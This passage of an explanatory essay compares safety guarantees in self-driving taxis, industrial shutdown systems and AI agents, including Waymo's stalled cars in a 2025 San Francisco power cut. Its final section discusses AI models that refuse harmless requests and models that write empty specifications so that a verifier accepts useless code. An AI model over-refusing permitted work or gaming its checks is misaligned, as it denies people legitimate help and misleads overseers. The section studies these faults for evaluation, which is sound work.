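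The machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich raised a different objection. A safety proof requires the car to estimate how uncertain its perception is. It can manage this for familiar kinds of variation, but nobody can guarantee that it will recognize everything it has never encountered. Predicting how others on the road will move is difficult for the same reason, because roads contain toddlers, deer and kangaroos, and companies keep selling new kinds of vehicle whose riders move in unfamiliar ways. Dietterich concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world.

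Defenders accept this in general but say their claim is narrower. They compare it to a proof that a program has no memory errors, which is useful even though a criminal can still trick an employee into revealing a password. The comparison works better for the distance rule than for driving as a whole. Someone who tricks an employee attacks something outside the program, whereas recognizing a cyclist is part of what a self-driving car has to do.

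Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately and statistically. They propose detecting every object with at least two independent sensing systems, so that both would have to fail at once, and estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. The estimate assumes that failures are nearly independent, but heavy fog, or an object that neither system's developers had thought of, could make both fail together.

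Some of the dispute concerns a design in which a learned program drives and a small, verified program blocks any action that breaks the rules. One critic expects that either the verified program will block so much that the car can't drive well, or nobody will be able to prove that the actions it permits are safe. Defenders answer that most of RSS requires only simple checks of speed and distance. They concede that the rule on evasive manoeuvres is harder to check, but say a car doesn't need it to avoid being at fault.

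Fulton and Platzer describe a working version of such a design for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. It uses two monitors derived from a proof:

1. The model monitor checks whether the latest movement of the car and its surroundings fits the equations.
2. If it does, the control monitor restricts the program to actions that the proof has shown to be safe.
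3. If it does not, the program may choose any action, because the proof no longer identifies the safe ones. A refined version rewards it for bringing events back into line with the model.

In experiments, this reward quickly returned the program to situations that the model covers, but it is not guaranteed to do so. A model monitor can also report a breach too late to help. If the car ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit, the monitor can detect this within moments, but the gap was already too short when the braking began.

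Dietterich suggested a more accurate name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", which was adopted in the argument from self-driving cars. He also proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. For a following car, the smallest assumption is that the vehicle ahead may stop instantly. Under that assumption, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries only 830 cars an hour, so a measure of progress also has to include how much traffic the lane can still carry.

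## Driverless taxis that stop in the road

A stationary car satisfies the RSS distance rule even when it is blocking an ambulance. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark signals and waited for staff to confirm that they could go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and stopped taxis delayed an ambulance, fire crews and buses.

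### The written assumptions of a driverless taxi

A driverless taxi's operational design domain contains its environmental assumptions. It lists the conditions the manufacturer designed the car for, such as streets, speeds, weather and times of day. The manufacturer claims that the car drives safely when those conditions hold. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, publishes a description of each company's domain.

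The car has to detect when it is about to leave this domain. It can compare its position with a map and its speed with a limit. Rain and fog are harder to check because the car has to estimate them from its sensor readings. Forecasts or staff have to supply information about conditions beyond the range of its sensors, such as a flooded street around the corner or a power cut across a district.

A car that cannot or should not continue its trip must reach a fail-safe state called a *minimal risk condition*, in which it is stable and stopped to reduce the risk of a crash. The term covers both stopping in the lane and pulling off the road to park. On a quiet street, the difference hardly matters to the passenger, but a car stopped in the lane can block the traffic behind it.

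A dark traffic light is within a Waymo car's domain. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles halt and then cross in turn. If a car's software is uncertain, the car sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the assistants respond to questions sent by a car, whose software can use or reject the advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, so they learn of a problem only when a car sends a question about it.

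### An assumption about how often cars ask

The confirmation check depends on somebody answering soon. Waymo introduced the check as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and says it worked during smaller power cuts. The company has not published how many simultaneous requests it planned for. In February 2026, it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This can be enough if requests are rare and spread out over time.

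Suppose 50 assistants are free to help one city and each answer takes a minute. They can handle 50 requests a minute. If 700 cars each send a request every ten minutes, 70 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 20. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait four minutes for an assistant.

This is the same kind of failure as the airport where a 101st plane arrives, except that the excess demand comes from the operator's own fleet. Each car can be inside its operational design domain while the fleet requests more help than the company can give. Describing the conditions for one car doesn't cover this, because how long a car waits for help depends on how many others are requesting it.

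Testing cars one at a time would not reveal the problem either. A small power cut shows whether a car sends the right question and follows the answer, but too few cars send questions at once to test the queue.

### The evening of 20 December

The timeline below draws on three sources. Waymo (2026) gave the company's account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's records, including those of the fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) includes the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive.

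| Time | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual number | Waymo |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes | SFMTA |
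| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on its way to a fire | SFMTA |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of obstructions than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| 20:24 | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because cars still had to park or drive back to a depot through the congestion. Some cars also blocked one another, and Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, points out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move. This is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car as independent.

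Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without help. Some later accounts give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), for example, refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved vehicles 62 times. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

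It is harder to establish how long the cars blocked roads. At two minutes or more each, the 1,593 stops add up to at least 53 hours. Waymo says the total includes ordinary traffic delays, and that an expert would have to review each stop to decide whether the car needed help. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the company declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The longest delay the city documented for a bus or other transit vehicle was 41 minutes.

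The two sides also disagree about how often emergency crews had to move cars themselves. Waymo knows of two cases, while the city's records contain at least four. The city believes its figure is too low because crews had more urgent work than filling in reports.

### When a safe stop becomes a hazard

A stationary car cannot run anyone over, so stopping removes most of the danger the car itself poses. Other drivers can usually go around it. The case for stopping is weaker when many cars stop for the same reason.

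Suppose an ambulance can take any of three routes, and a stopped car blocks each route 1% of the time. If the blockages are independent, all three routes are blocked once in a million trips. A power cut makes this far more likely because it affects cars on every route at once, just as one flight plan disabled both the main and backup systems at NATS.

A fire or a medical emergency gets worse while the taxis stand still. "No patient dies because a car blocks the ambulance" is a safety property that requires the car to move, like the fuel property for an aircraft that needs to land. The car's instruction to wait for confirmation protects people in the junction but not a patient several streets away.

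The stopped cars also took up emergency dispatchers' time on a day when they received about 40% more calls than average, mostly unrelated to Waymo. The dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for emergency services and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Remote assistance and the hotline were supposed to limit the harm from a stopped car, but both became overloaded in the same emergency.

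Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they called five times without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and did not blame the cars' software (The Independent, *Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*). He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the surge in requests.

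An earthquake could be much worse than the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also disrupted mobile networks. Waymo attributes the December stops to a backlog of requests for help, but a car that has lost its connection can't reach an assistant, however many are on duty.

### The case for stopping

Waymo says its cars wait because they might otherwise enter a junction when they shouldn't. A wrong decision there could kill somebody within seconds, whereas a short wait usually only delays other people. The company told San Francisco officials that its vehicles have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in the city than human drivers. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) says Waymo's comparisons use average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities.

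A reduction of that size would be a large benefit, and it is a good reason not to make cars reckless at junctions. But the figure covers all driving, so it doesn't show how many injuries the confirmation stops prevent. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out any harm to a patient whose condition worsens because a taxi holds up an ambulance.

A fair comparison would weigh the injuries that stopping prevents against the harm it causes. Outsiders cannot currently make this comparison because Waymo treats its detailed records of stops as confidential, and the city did not design its emergency records to measure the effect of driverless cars.

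### What Waymo changed

In its January filing, Waymo described two changes. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars the reason for the dark signals and reduces the number of requests they send about them. An internal alert also warns staff when these requests suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner.

Marking a region reduces the number of confirmation requests instead of adding people to answer them. However, it also makes it less likely that a person will check the decision of a car that has misjudged a dark junction. Waymo's record of 7,000 crossings suggests that its cars can usually manage without this check, though the company has not said how many of those crossings followed a confirmation.

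The alert is a run-time monitor for the assumption that had failed. But as Waymo describes it, the alert counts only requests about dark signals. Cars can also get stuck because of floods, crowds or road closures.

Waymo told the March hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. It gave no figure for the additional staff. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

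### Crowds, floods and motorways in 2026

Later incidents had other causes. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On 4 July, about a dozen of the company's cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display, amid heavy traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Stopping is a stable state only while the car has enough power to drive away, and some of these cars stood for so long that their batteries ran out. Tow trucks had to remove several cars.

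In floods, Waymo's cars have erred both by driving on, which endangers passengers, and by stopping too readily, which obstructs other road users. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. It updated the software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that in November, cars in San Francisco stopped in or near floodwater and obstructed traffic. Waymo paused its service in the city until the weather improved.

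A company can also enforce the operational design domain by pausing the whole service. Acting on a forecast can keep cars off the streets before they reach water they can't assess. If the company waits until cars are stuck, the pause prevents new trips, but someone still has to clear the stuck cars.

A regulator can narrow the domain too. The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways in November, and the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, quotes a DMV spokesperson as saying the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. In one incident, three cars drove into the same zone.

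### Stops that people cause on purpose

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco deliberately made driverless cars stop in the street. They could do this without access to the software, because anyone nearby can stop a car that is designed to stop under uncertainty.

A login system that locks an account after five wrong guesses has a similar weakness, because an attacker can guess wrongly on purpose to keep the owner out. In both cases, the safe response to a suspicious situation is to refuse service, and an opponent can create that situation at will.

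Records of ordinary driving are a poor guide to this risk, because a kind of stop that is rare in them may become common once people want to cause it. Making the cars less sensitive would make it harder for protesters to stop them, but the cars could then also ignore a real hazard that looks much the same. A safer remedy is to make stops easier to end, for example by ensuring that staff answer quickly and that emergency crews can move the car.

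Stopping can also endanger the passenger. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that vandals attacked a Waymo car, leaving its passenger in grave danger with no way to make the car leave. A human taxi driver could have tried to drive away.

### Rules on stoppages

California has gone furthest in setting deadlines. The DMV adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, and their emergency provisions took effect on 1 July. Together with a further rule reported in October, they require the following:

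- Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- When emergency officials close off an area, the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave and avoid it within two minutes.
- If a car breaks a traffic law, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The company must report the details within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases.
- Companies face penalties if their vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes.

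The reporting deadlines come from SFist's *Driverless Cars Will Start Getting Tickets In California Starting July 1* (2026). The article also reports that the DMV can limit a fleet's size, area and speed, restrict its use in certain weather, and suspend a permit after serious or repeated violations. The penalty for blocking emergency crews comes from Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

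These deadlines turn "the company will deal with a stopped car" into requirements that officials can time. The hotline calls in December would clearly have broken the 30-second rule. The two-minute rule may not clear a street. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes it as a duty to direct the fleet, and a car stuck in gridlock cannot move however quickly the instruction arrives. Thirty minutes is also a long time for a patient who needs an ambulance, so the new penalty is useful mainly as an incentive to prevent long blockages.

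San Francisco had asked for more in its February filing. It wanted companies to write emergency plans scaled to the size of their fleets, test them with public agencies, and disclose the number, duration and location of stops. Scaling the plans would address the assumption that failed in December, because a plan that works for 100 cars may not work for 1,000. Waymo had argued in its own filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the Commission to address in its proceeding.

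Rules elsewhere focus more on the stop itself. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep to their lane automatically while a human driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must slow to a standstill with its hazard lights on. This protects the people in and around the car, but the regulation sets no deadline for removing the car from the road. UN negotiators have drafted a wider regulation that covers vehicles with no driver on board.

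Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without human control. The Act leaves most technical requirements to regulations and sets no time limit for clearing a stopped car. Before a driverless taxi service can get a permit, the Act requires the issuing authority to consult the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially.

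## Emergency shutdown systems and the rate of demands

Chemical and nuclear plants have automatic systems whose only task is to stop the plant when something goes wrong. Typically, a sensor measures the pressure in a pipe, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the flow if the pressure is too high. An event that requires the system to act is called a *demand*. Engineers write the expected number of demands per year into the specification and can later compare this environmental assumption with records. It is a maximum, like the limit of 100 planes, whereas the assumption about runway traffic was a minimum.

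### Low demand and high demand

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is its counterpart for the process industry. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, set out the three modes of operation:

- **Low demand:** the system acts only on demand, and demands come at most once a year.
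- **High demand:** the system acts only on demand, but demands come more than once a year.
- **Continuous:** the system keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, as railway signals do.

Engineers measure failure differently in each mode. When demands are rare, a fault can stay hidden for months without doing harm, because the plant doesn't need the system until a demand arrives. Engineers therefore calculate the average *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), which is the chance that the system is out of order when a demand arrives. When demands are frequent, one soon occurs after a dangerous fault, so almost every such fault leads to a hazardous event. Engineers then use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

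Each measure has its own scale of safety integrity levels (SIL), where a higher level means a more reliable system.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Nothing physical changes at one demand a year, the boundary between low-demand and high-demand mode. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, calls the division "somewhat arbitrary" and proposes a single formula for both modes. IEC 61511 permits either measure in high-demand mode, and Lundteigen and colleagues complain that it gives no guidance on choosing between them. The division will probably remain in the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic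 safety-related systems*, since the 2025 draft still defines all three modes.

### One channel, tested once a year

The simplest shutdown system has one channel, meaning one sensor, one computer and one valve. Some of its dangerous faults stay hidden until a test or a demand reveals them. Suppose such faults occur at a constant rate λ, and a test every τ hours finds and removes them.

1. Immediately after a test, the channel works.
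2. The probability that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small.
3. This probability rises in a straight line from 0 to λτ, when the next test resets it.
4. The average over the interval is half the final value:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

If a shutdown system has 10⁻⁶ failures an hour and is tested every 8,760 hours (one year), its PFD is about 0.0044, so it fails on about one demand in 230. If a demand comes once in ten years, the rate of hazardous events is about 0.00044 a year, or one in about 2,300 years.

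The PFD puts this channel in SIL 2, but in high-demand mode its failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour only just puts it in SIL 1. A SIL therefore means little without the demand rate. In *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) similarly say that a PFD cannot serve as an acceptance criterion unless the engineer also specifies the expected number of demands.

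### When demands come more often than assumed

Multiplying the PFD by the demand rate gives the right number of hazardous events only while demands are rare. At higher rates it gives too many, because a missed demand reveals the fault. If the plant repairs the system before restarting, each fault causes at most one hazardous event. A formula by Henley and Kumamoto, which Analog Devices' *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters* explains, takes this into account:

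hazardous events = λ(1 − e^(−δτ/2))

Here δ is the demand rate. The formula multiplies the fault rate by the chance that a demand arrives within half a test interval, the average time a fault stays hidden if no demand reveals it. The table applies the formula to the same channel.

| Demands per year | PFD × demand rate (events a year) | Henley–Kumamoto (events a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.00043 |
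| 1 | 0.0044 | 0.0034 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.0087 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.0088 |

If the specification assumes one demand every ten years but the plant produces ten a year, hazardous events become about 20 times as frequent, or one every 115 years. The equipment, its tests and the calculated PFD of 0.0044 stay the same.

More frequent testing can compensate for more frequent demands, but only up to a point. Lundteigen and colleagues give the example of a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare, where a valve must open if the pressure gets too high. If the valve fails, a mechanical safety device should open at a slightly higher pressure. They accept both failing together once in 10,000 years. With two demands a year, the valve's system needs a PFD of 0.005 and a test about every 100 days. With 20 demands a year, it needs a PFD of 0.0005, which is SIL 3, and a test every ten days. Such frequent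 tests disrupt the plant and wear out the equipment. Lundteigen and colleagues therefore recommend giving credit for successful responses to real demands as well as for regular tests.

When demands count as tests, more frequent demands can make hazardous events less frequent. Eisinger and colleagues simulated a system with two channels, either of which could carry out the shutdown, and found this effect over part of the range of demand rates, especially when regular tests were far apart. When one channel responds to a demand, staff can discover that the other has failed and repair it before both are out of order. But because the plant has shut down as it should, they will miss the failure unless they record the demand and check each channel afterwards.

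### A valve that is always shut

A valve that is always shut never fails to shut on demand, so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is zero. This is better than SIL 4 requires, but it is achieved through refusal of service, since the plant produces nothing.

Engineers guard against it with a second number, the rate of *spurious trips*, which are shutdowns that occur without a demand. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious trip rate for every shutdown function, but safety engineers often ignore it because they are preoccupied with the PFD. The maximum acts as a service guarantee. A valve that keeps closing without reason will exceed it, however good its PFD.

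Spurious trips also affect safety. Operators who no longer trust a system may bypass it, and people can make mistakes during every restart. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, give the example of a railway signalling system that trips. Staff then have to direct trains by hand for a while and could let two onto the same section of track.

IEC 61508 nevertheless classes a fault that causes a spurious trip as a "safe failure". Designers decide how much redundancy a system needs using the *safe failure fraction*, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected by the system's own diagnostics. A device with one undetected dangerous failure and one safe failure per million hours has a fraction of 50%. If it had nine safe failures instead of one, its fraction would be 90%. It would be no better at stopping the plant when necessary and would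 stop it needlessly nine times as often, but the standard might require less redundancy. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, question whether rules based on this fraction have their intended effect.

### One out of two, or two out of three

Redundant sensors can reduce both kinds of failure, depending on how the system combines their signals. In *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two sensors can stop the plant. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) compares this to two switches in series, where opening either one breaks the circuit. In *two-out-of-three* voting, at least two of the three sensors must signal a shutdown before the plant stops.

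The first two columns of figures below come from PTQ (2024), a trade magazine for refineries, which offers them only as an illustration. They are based on the assumption that sensors fail independently. The last two columns come from applying Ye's formulas to the same sensors, assuming that 5% of failures affect all of them at once.

| Voting | PFD, independent | Spurious trips a year, independent | PFD, 5% shared | Spurious trips a year, 5% shared |
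|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.00013 | 0.02 | 0.0006 | 0.02 |
| Two out of three | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |

One-out-of-two voting has the lowest PFD because both sensors must fail before the system misses a demand. But a false signal from either sensor stops the plant, so it has twice as many spurious trips as a single sensor. Two-out-of-three voting misses a demand if any two sensors fail. There are three such pairs instead of one, so the PFD is about three times as high if failures are independent. Spurious trips, however, are more than 60 times rarer.

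Shared failures, such as the single software error that disabled both of NATS's flight-plan systems, cause most missed demands in both arrangements, which narrows the difference in PFD. Two-out-of-three voting then misses only about 1.4 times as many demands as the other arrangement and still has one-fortieth as many spurious trips.

Two-out-of-three voting can be safer overall. If a demand occurs once in ten years and 5% of failures are shared, one-out-of-two voting prevents about 0.000024 more hazardous events a year but causes about 0.02 more spurious trips a year. If more than one in 800 spurious trips leads to an equally serious accident, for example during the restart, the extra trips do more harm than the lower PFD prevents.

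### Shutdowns per 7,000 hours

A plant can meet a limit on yearly spurious trips and still sit idle. A valve that closes once without cause and stays shut has one spurious trip, and a valve that nobody ever opened has none. To detect these cases, engineers also have to check how long the plant ran.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does this when it counts unplanned *scrams*, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Regulatory Assessment Performance Indicator Guideline* (2013) gives the formula:

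unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 / critical hours in the last four quarters

A reactor is critical when it sustains a chain reaction, so critical hours are roughly the hours it runs. The figure of 7,000 represents a year of operation at about 80% availability. The count includes automatic and manual scrams, whether caused by real disturbances, equipment failures, human error or spurious signals. It excludes planned tests and precautionary shutdowns before events such as tornadoes. The regulator watches a plant more closely if the value is above 3, responds more strongly if it is above 6, and considers it unacceptable above 25.

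The guideline sets a minimum of 2,400 critical hours over the four quarters. If a reactor has fewer, the indicator appears as "N/A", because a small denominator can make the rate misleadingly high. The operator must still report the scrams and the hours. The table shows the effect on four imaginary reactors.

| Critical hours | Unplanned scrams | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Indicator shown |
|---|---|---|---|
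| 8,000 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.8 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 4.67 | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 3.5 | N/A |
| 0 | 0 | Undefined | N/A |

The reactor that never ran is the best of the four by raw count. The rate distinguishes the two reactors that had two scrams each, and the minimum prevents the idle reactor from getting a perfect score.

A short period can also make a reactor's scram rate look too low. A reactor that averages three scrams per 7,000 hours has about a 36% chance of having none in 2,400 hours. The minimum period removes the least reliable values, but a reactor just above it can still have few scrams by chance.

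Counting manual scrams could make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor when in doubt. According to the NRC, concerns about the scram indicators led the industry to propose replacements that counted unplanned "shutdowns", and a six-month trial began in October 2000. The 2013 guideline still counts scrams, including manual ones.

### Harm per unit of service

A raw count of accidents falls when a system operates less. Dividing by flights, passenger miles or operating hours removes this advantage, because a system that halves its service must also halve its accidents to keep the same rate.

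The rate of harm has to be measured per unit of what people want from the system. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is already a rate, but it counts failures per demand, and a demand is a call to stop the plant. The plant's purpose is to run, so its harm should be measured per hour of operation or per tonne of product. Those hours or tonnes also have to be comparable, because a plant could improve its rate by running only under the easiest conditions, just as a self-driving car could by collecting its test miles on empty roads.

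Even a well-chosen rate doesn't require any particular amount of service. A reactor that runs for 2,500 hours without a scram scores as well as one that runs for 8,000. If society needs the electricity, the specification has to state separately how much the reactor must produce. Raw counts remain useful for people who live near the plant, since their risk depends on the total number of accidents, not the plant's output.

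### Checking the assumed rate against records

The Norwegian research institute SINTEF has published a guideline on keeping shutdown systems at their required safety level throughout their working life. The basic check on the demand rate is to count demands and compare the total with the number in the specification. Staff have to separate real demands from spurious trips, since a simple list of shutdowns includes both. They also have to count demands that the system missed and another safety device handled, or the record will leave out the failures that matter most.

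Suppose the specification assumes one demand in ten years, and a plant records three in its first five. If the assumption were right, three or more would occur in five years only about 1.4% of the time, so the engineers should look for a cause. Five years without a demand would be much weaker evidence that the assumption is right. Even if the true rate were one demand every two years, five times the assumed rate, the plant would have about an 8% chance of seeing none in that time. The plant would need 30 years without a demand to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in ten years. Engineers can get an answer sooner by combining records from several plants, provided that the plants really are similar.

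The demand rate can also change after a correct initial estimate. Other layers of protection can reduce the burden on a shutdown function (Intertek, 2026). If the ordinary control system deteriorates, or someone switches off another safeguard, more disturbances reach the shutdown system.

When records show more demands than assumed, engineers can remove the causes of the demands, add redundancy or test more often. If demands on the single channel with yearly tests rose from one in ten years to one a year, engineers would have to test it about every five weeks to keep hazardous events as rare as before.

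## AI agents that pass safety checks by refusing or by checking nothing

In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions such as sending an email, editing a file or running a program. An agent that declines every request has a perfect record of avoiding harm, just as a shutdown valve that never opens has zero probability of failure on demand.

An agent can also pass a safety check because the check tests nothing. Some agents write both a program and the specification that a verifier checks it against, and the specification can be so weak that a useless program meets it. The checks that decide whether an agent has finished a task can be too weak in the same way.

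### Harmless requests that look harmful

Evaluators add requests that a model ought to fulfil, so that it can't pass by refusing everything. XSTest, a benchmark from 2024, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. For example, a model might refuse a safe question about how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill". The refusal rate on the safe prompts measures over-refusal.

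Safe and unsafe prompts need separate scores, because the combined score of a model that refuses everything or answers everything depends only on the mix of prompts. Of the 450 prompts, 250 are safe, so refusing everything scores 44% and answering everything scores 56%. With 20 safe prompts instead of 250, refusing everything would score 91%.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest and reports a third measure, the rate of harmful responses, because a model that doesn't refuse a harmful request hasn't necessarily complied with it. The harm label is also imperfect because it includes responses that only repeat the request or begin to comply.

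None of these numbers measures whether the answers to the safe prompts were useful. Evaluators can check an agent's usefulness by tracking how often it completes ordinary tasks. AgentDojo, another benchmark from 2024, has 97 tasks, such as managing email and booking travel, and 629 security tests in which an outsider tries to divert the agent from its task. It separately records how often the agent completes its task and how often the outsider succeeds.

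The safe prompts in XSTest are deliberately difficult, so a model that refuses 10% of them will probably refuse a much smaller share of ordinary requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of open-weight models, warns that results depend heavily on the benchmark, the mix of prompts, how people use the model and the choice of evaluator. The evaluator is usually another language model, which may have learned its own bias about what counts as harmful, so the audit uses two evaluators from different model families and analyses where they disagree.

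Some over-refusal comes from the wording of the training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides the refusals used in safety training into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot …") and a rationale that explains the harm. In its examples, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts refuses harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, while a version trained only on rationales refuses just the harmful ones. The paper attributes this difference to stock statements teaching the model to react to superficial cues instead of the meaning of the request. If that is right, developers can reduce some false refusals without accepting more harm.

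### How much refusal severe misuse can justify

Better training cannot remove every conflict, because a harmful request and a harmless one may have the same words. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might ask the same question about a virus. The model has to treat both the same way unless it has information about the person asking.

A simple calculation shows where people disagree. Let p be the probability that answering a particular kind of question leads to serious harm that would not otherwise happen. Let H be the size of that harm, and B the benefit of answering when no harm follows. Refusing is better on average if

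pH > (1 − p)B

If H is a million times B, refusal is better whenever p exceeds about one in a million. A model could then be right to turn away hundreds of thousands of harmless people to stop one dangerous person. This is the strongest argument for strict refusal in areas such as biological weapons, where a single misuse could kill many people.

One can argue for answering more questions by disputing the values of p and B. If the same information is in a textbook, refusing prevents little harm, so p is smaller than one would estimate from the number of malicious users. B may also be large, because people who develop vaccines or repair security flaws need detailed answers about the dangers they work against, and refusing them can make a disaster more likely.

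There is little evidence for either p or H, and a high enough guess for H justifies refusing almost anything. The same reasoning would have kept every self-driving car off the road. But the absence of disasters so far does not show that p is negligible, since even a serious risk can go years without causing one. A developer can avoid part of the dispute by checking who is asking and giving vetted researchers fuller access. This lowers p for that group, but people who cannot prove their credentials still face refusals, and the vetting can fail.

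### A proof about nothing

Formal verification is meant to give stronger assurance about programs that language models write. A verifier such as Dafny or Verus proves that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. The *precondition*, marked "requires", is the environment assumption and defines which inputs are permitted. The *postcondition*, marked "ensures", is the guarantee and defines what must be true of the result.

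Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest number m in a list, and it produces these three lines:

```
requires the list is not empty
ensures  m ≥ 0
m := 0
```

The verifier accepts them because 0 is not negative. For the list 5, 3, 7, the function returns 0 instead of 7. The result depends entirely on the first two lines:

| Precondition | Postcondition | Verdict on "m := 0" |
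|---|---|---|
| The list is not empty | m is the largest number | Rejected |
| The list is not empty | m ≥ 0 | Accepted |
| The list is not empty | true | Accepted, like any program that stops without an error |
| false | m is the largest number | Accepted, because no input is permitted |

The last row is a form of refusal, since the function accepts no inputs. The fault becomes visible when another verified program calls the function, because the verifier cannot prove that the caller meets the precondition. An empty postcondition likewise becomes a problem when the caller's proof relies on a property of the result. If nothing calls the function, its specification goes untested, as with a runway that receives no requests.

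### How often models write empty specifications

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested for both faults. It used the Verus verifier to try to prove that each precondition was equivalent to "false" or each postcondition to "true". The programs came from five language models, run within four systems for generating verified programs, on 762 tasks. Of the 7,081 accepted programs, 104 (1.5%) had one of the two faults, nearly always a postcondition equivalent to "true".

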